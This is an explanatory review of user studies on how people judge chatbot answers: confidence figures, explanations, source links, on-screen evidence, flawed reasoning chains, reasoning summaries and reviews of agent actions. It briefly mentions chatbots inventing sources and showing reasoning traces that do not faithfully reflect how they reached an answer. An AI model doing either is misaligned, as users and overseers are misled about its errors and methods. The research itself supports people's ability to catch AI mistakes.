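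Counting how often repeated attempts gave the same answer was a worse guide, scoring 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. A display such as "all four attempts agree" would have made those wrong answers look especially reliable.

Meyer and colleagues also looked at longer text, which is closer to how people use chatbots. DeepSeek wrote 100 short biographical claims with a confidence figure for each, and the researchers checked the claims against Wikipedia. DeepSeek's average confidence was 92% for the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, so the 83% figure is very uncertain. But if that figure is typical, a chatbot that labels everything above 80% as "high confidence" would put that label on many of its false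 claims.

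## Reasons, sources and visible reasoning in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually give reasons with an answer and sometimes link to web pages. Some also show the steps they seem to have worked through first. A reader can look for a flaw in the reasons or open a link, so these additions could expose errors that a confidence figure would not. They could also make wrong answers more convincing.

### Explanations and links for hard questions

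In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links separately. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after seeing an answer from an AI called Theta. ChatGPT-4o wrote Theta's answers and explanations, and the AI search engine Perplexity supplied the links. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves, and they got no feedback.

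Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without a one-paragraph explanation and with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations, so Theta was right half the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
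| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, participants accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The researchers had kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

Explanations made people accept more right answers (up 11 points) and more wrong ones (up about 5), but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

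When there were no links, participants thought Theta's explanations justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones, rating them 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7 on average. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. They wanted to ask one about two thirds of the time after a bare answer, but 28% of the time when Theta gave an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

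Links alone gave the highest accuracy here, but only because Theta was wrong so often. If people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers from an AI that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 69% with links alone and 74% with links and explanations. The two displays would give equal accuracy if the AI were right about 57% of the time. A developer with an accurate chatbot could raise users' accuracy by adding explanations, even though users would accept more of the chatbot's errors.

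### Who opened the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37% of the time and accepted Theta's wrong answer the other 63%. The share of right answers was 24% for people who had links but didn't open any, and 20% when there were no links.

Only a little over half of the improvement on wrong answers came from cases where someone opened a link. In the other cases, perhaps the list of links prompted people to think harder, or the missing explanation left them less convinced. The comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't is also uncertain, because careful people may click more and answer better anyway.

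The links in this experiment were unusually good. They led to real and mostly accurate pages even when Theta was wrong, so a wrong answer often came with links to pages that contradicted it. Links would not help users catch errors this way if a chatbot invented its sources or cited pages with the same mistake. They could still make its answers more convincing, since some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible.

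Asking a chatbot follow-up questions doesn't seem to be a good substitute for checking its sources. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants then repeated the questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or give reasons it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

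### Why contradictions give errors away

Three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained a contradiction, compared with none of the 12 for right answers. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million.

A false statement in a fluent explanation looks like a true one to someone who doesn't know the subject. If the explanation had said Brazil has 300 million people, a reader would have had to look up the real figure to catch the error. She can catch the contradiction just by comparing two numbers on the screen and noticing that one is about half the other. A contradiction proves that something in the text is wrong, though it doesn't always show which part.

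| Explanation for a wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Consistent | 83% |
| Contradictory | 70% |

The contradictions cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that contradicted itself. Some may not have read the explanation closely, and others may not have done the division.

The researchers didn't add the contradictions deliberately, and all of them occurred in answers to the same three questions, so people may have doubted those wrong answers for other reasons. A stricter test would show some participants the contradictory explanation and others a version edited to support the same wrong answer without contradiction.

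Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. Users would then have to remember that most wrong answers contain none. In this set, 12 of the 21 answers without a contradiction were right (57%), only slightly above the 50% for all answers. The used-car buyers treated agreement between an AI's separate verdicts as confirmation, which suggests that people could easily read too much into an answer with no contradictions highlighted.

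### Evidence on the same screen

People may open more sources if they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system based on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

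One group saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty. The control group saw only the verdict and percentage.

| What participants saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

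The explanations did not change how often people used the AI's verdicts or how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones, although the experiment could have missed differences of a few points. Participants with explanations opened fewer documents and did about as well, so the explanations may have saved them some reading. These explanations quoted or summarised particular passages, which may have made them easier to check than Theta's.

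All but three of the 208 people opened at least one document, while most of Theta's users never opened a link. Convenience probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differed, as these participants had to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to use. In early trials, the researchers instead asked people whether the claims were true, and some read the evidence and largely ignored the AI.

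Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let participants evaluate the AI successfully. Participants did much better than Theta's users, but their choice was easier, because someone who suspected an error could choose "do more research" without working out the right answer. Every group also had the evidence, so the experiment can't show that the evidence was the reason. A group without it would have shown how much it helped.

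The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants looked for other signs of reliability, especially statistics. This could mislead them, since false claims can also include precise figures. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, even though the researchers had chosen claims for which certainty didn't predict correctness.

Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (submitted July 2026), reprints this study as a chapter. The two publications therefore count as one experiment, and the thesis's reported correlation between questionnaire answers and reliance comes from the same 208 people.

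### Reasoning with a flaw in it

Some chatbots show a chain of thought, the written steps that lead to the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faulty steps. Each of the 800 US participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

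GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, wrote the original chains, and the researchers checked that they were sound. They then made three kinds of faulty chain:

- an omission, made by deleting a step that the verdict depended on and smoothing over the gap
- a contradiction, made by rewriting a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one
- a hallucination, made by adding a plausible detail that wasn't in the picture or the description.

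Participants said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Chain | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

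When the chain of reasoning was sound, 15.5% of people still reported an error. Deleting a step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, while the other two kinds of flaw raised it by more than 50.

People noticed contradictions more often here than the results with Theta would suggest, perhaps because the researchers asked them directly about errors. Chatbot users normally have to think to ask whether an answer contains errors.

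An invented example shows why a missing step is so hard to see. Suppose a traveller asks whether she can get her money back for a flight, and the chatbot reasons as follows:

1. The airline gives a full refund if a customer cancels within 24 hours of booking.
2. You booked your ticket on 3 May.
3. You cancelled it on 4 May.
4. You will therefore get a full refund.

The first three statements can all be true together, but the chain doesn't establish that she cancelled within 24 hours. If she booked at 9 a.m. and cancelled at 6 p.m. the next day, 33 hours had passed and she will get nothing. Most readers would supply the missing step without noticing, because "one day later" sounds like 24 hours.

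She could spot the other kinds of flaw in the text itself. If another step mentioned that she had waited two days to cancel, she could notice the conflict. If the chatbot claimed she had booked through a travel agent, she would know it had made this up. But to notice the omission, she has to think of the missing information herself.

The wording of the question may also have lowered the detection rate. Someone who noticed a gap might not call it a factual or logical error, especially if the missing premise seemed too obvious to state. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of their omissions may have looked like obvious premises left unstated. Omissions still matter because they were also the most common flaw when the researchers had GPT-5.2 label unedited chains from six models.

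AI checkers have trouble with omissions too. When the researchers asked a model the same general question as the participants, it caught 31% of the omissions. When told to look for missing premises, it caught 90% but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning chains, up from 20%.

### Trusting the conclusion more than the steps

For half of the participants, the verdict matched the label that human annotators had given the situation. For the rest, it was the opposite.

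| Chain | Trust, verdict matches | Trust, verdict opposite | Reported an error, verdict matches | Reported an error, verdict opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.45 | 1.97 | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 3.72 | 1.98 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 3.10 | 1.55 | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 3.02 | 1.43 | 51% | 78% |

Participants trusted the system more when it reached the matching verdict using an invented detail (3.02) than when it reached the opposite verdict through sound reasoning (1.97). Across the whole experiment, trust correlated more strongly with agreement (r = 0.82) than with reporting an error (r = −0.45).

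A hallucination in the steps did lower trust, by 1.4 points among people who saw the matching verdict, but reversing the verdict of a sound chain of reasoning lowered it by 2.5 points.

This may be justified. The trust question was about similar judgements in future, and someone who thinks a verdict is morally wrong has a good reason not to want more like it. They may also reasonably suspect a flaw in the reasoning behind it. Even if every step is coherent, people can reject an ethical conclusion because they weigh the considerations differently.

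The danger is greatest when a user already believes the wrong answer, because she has little reason to suspect the steps, even though checking them may be her only chance of finding the mistake. In the experiment, people who saw the matching verdict reported fewer errors in every kind of chain, including the sound ones. Agreement therefore seems to make people less willing to report an error, whether or not there is one.

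Missed omissions often went together with high trust or agreement. This happened in 27.5% of the cases with an omission, about twice the rate for contradictions and hallucinations. (An appendix gives 35% to 42% for omissions under the same definition, so the exact rate is unclear.)

Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of cases when the steps contained phrases such as "without doubt", and in 50.4% when the steps contained words such as "perhaps". These averages appear to include reasoning chains without errors, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct reports.

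### Evidence, record or effort

A user may take visible reasoning as evidence for the answer, as a record of how the model reached it, or as a sign that the model worked hard.

If a user takes a chatbot's visible reasoning as evidence for its answer, she can check each step against the facts, wherever the steps came from. If she takes it as a record of how the model reached the answer, she can look for unreliable methods, such as relying on a patient's age to diagnose pneumonia, but only if the text describes what the model did. If she takes it as a sign of effort, a long wait or a long page of text may reassure her even if she reads none of it.

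The experiments with Theta, the fact-checking system and the flawed chains tested reasoning as evidence, but none varied whether the text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and cautions that traces don't always do so. Yet when Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as at least a partial account of how it had reached its answers.

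*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a study that comes closer to testing this. Its participants found answers with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as answers with faithful ones when they saw the two separately. This is to be expected, since nothing in an explanation's text shows whether it is faithful.

There is less evidence about how the appearance of effort affects people. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a chatbot displayed its "thinking" for five seconds before replying to people's problems with habits or feelings. The display emphasised either emotional support or expertise, and a control group saw none. The experiment measured how people perceived the chatbot, and such problems rarely have a right answer that people could accept or reject. The earlier finding that longer explanations raise readers' confidence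 without helping them spot errors could mean that people treat length as a sign of care, or that they find the extra content convincing. To isolate the effect of apparent effort, researchers could show the same answer after a progress bar with no readable reasoning.

### Full traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full trace. To compare summaries with full traces, they used DeepSeek R1, an older model whose full trace is available. They recruited high-school graduates to judge its answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, which the participants were unlikely to be able to solve themselves. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers. The acceptance rates for wrong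 answers below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace were exactly as accurate as people who saw arguments on both sides. Compared with people given no explanation, they accepted right answers 15 points more often but wrong answers only 2 points more often. These results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference.

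Participants did accept wrong answers least often when shown arguments on both sides, which would matter most where errors could do serious harm. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgements and could easily be 10 points off, so the experiment can't establish which display is best. The summaries, which are closest to what current products show, had little apparent effect. Participants also rated traces and summaries the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer.

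A clearer layout doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, and planted a false premise or a wrong calculation in some of it. Participants preferred formats that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain sequence of steps. With the formats they preferred, they also reported more errors in sound reasoning and tended to trust the output without wanting to verify it.

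The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the six formats for questions that required combining facts from several texts. If those errors were harder to find, the two formats would look worse in the overall average, so they also report each type of task separately.

When an AI agent carries out a task on a computer, the user may have to review a long series of actions instead of a few paragraphs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a small study in which 12 people checked such an agent's work. Six said they had accepted a wrong result because the process seemed reasonable, and four mentioned the evidence on display. One of these four had seen support for every criterion that came to mind, but such a check can miss criteria the user didn't think of.

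Participants in that study particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and two of them used the assumptions to find errors. Listing assumptions is a promising way to expose omissions. If the chatbot in the refund example had listed "I assume you cancelled within 24 hours", the traveller would only have had to check the time on her booking.
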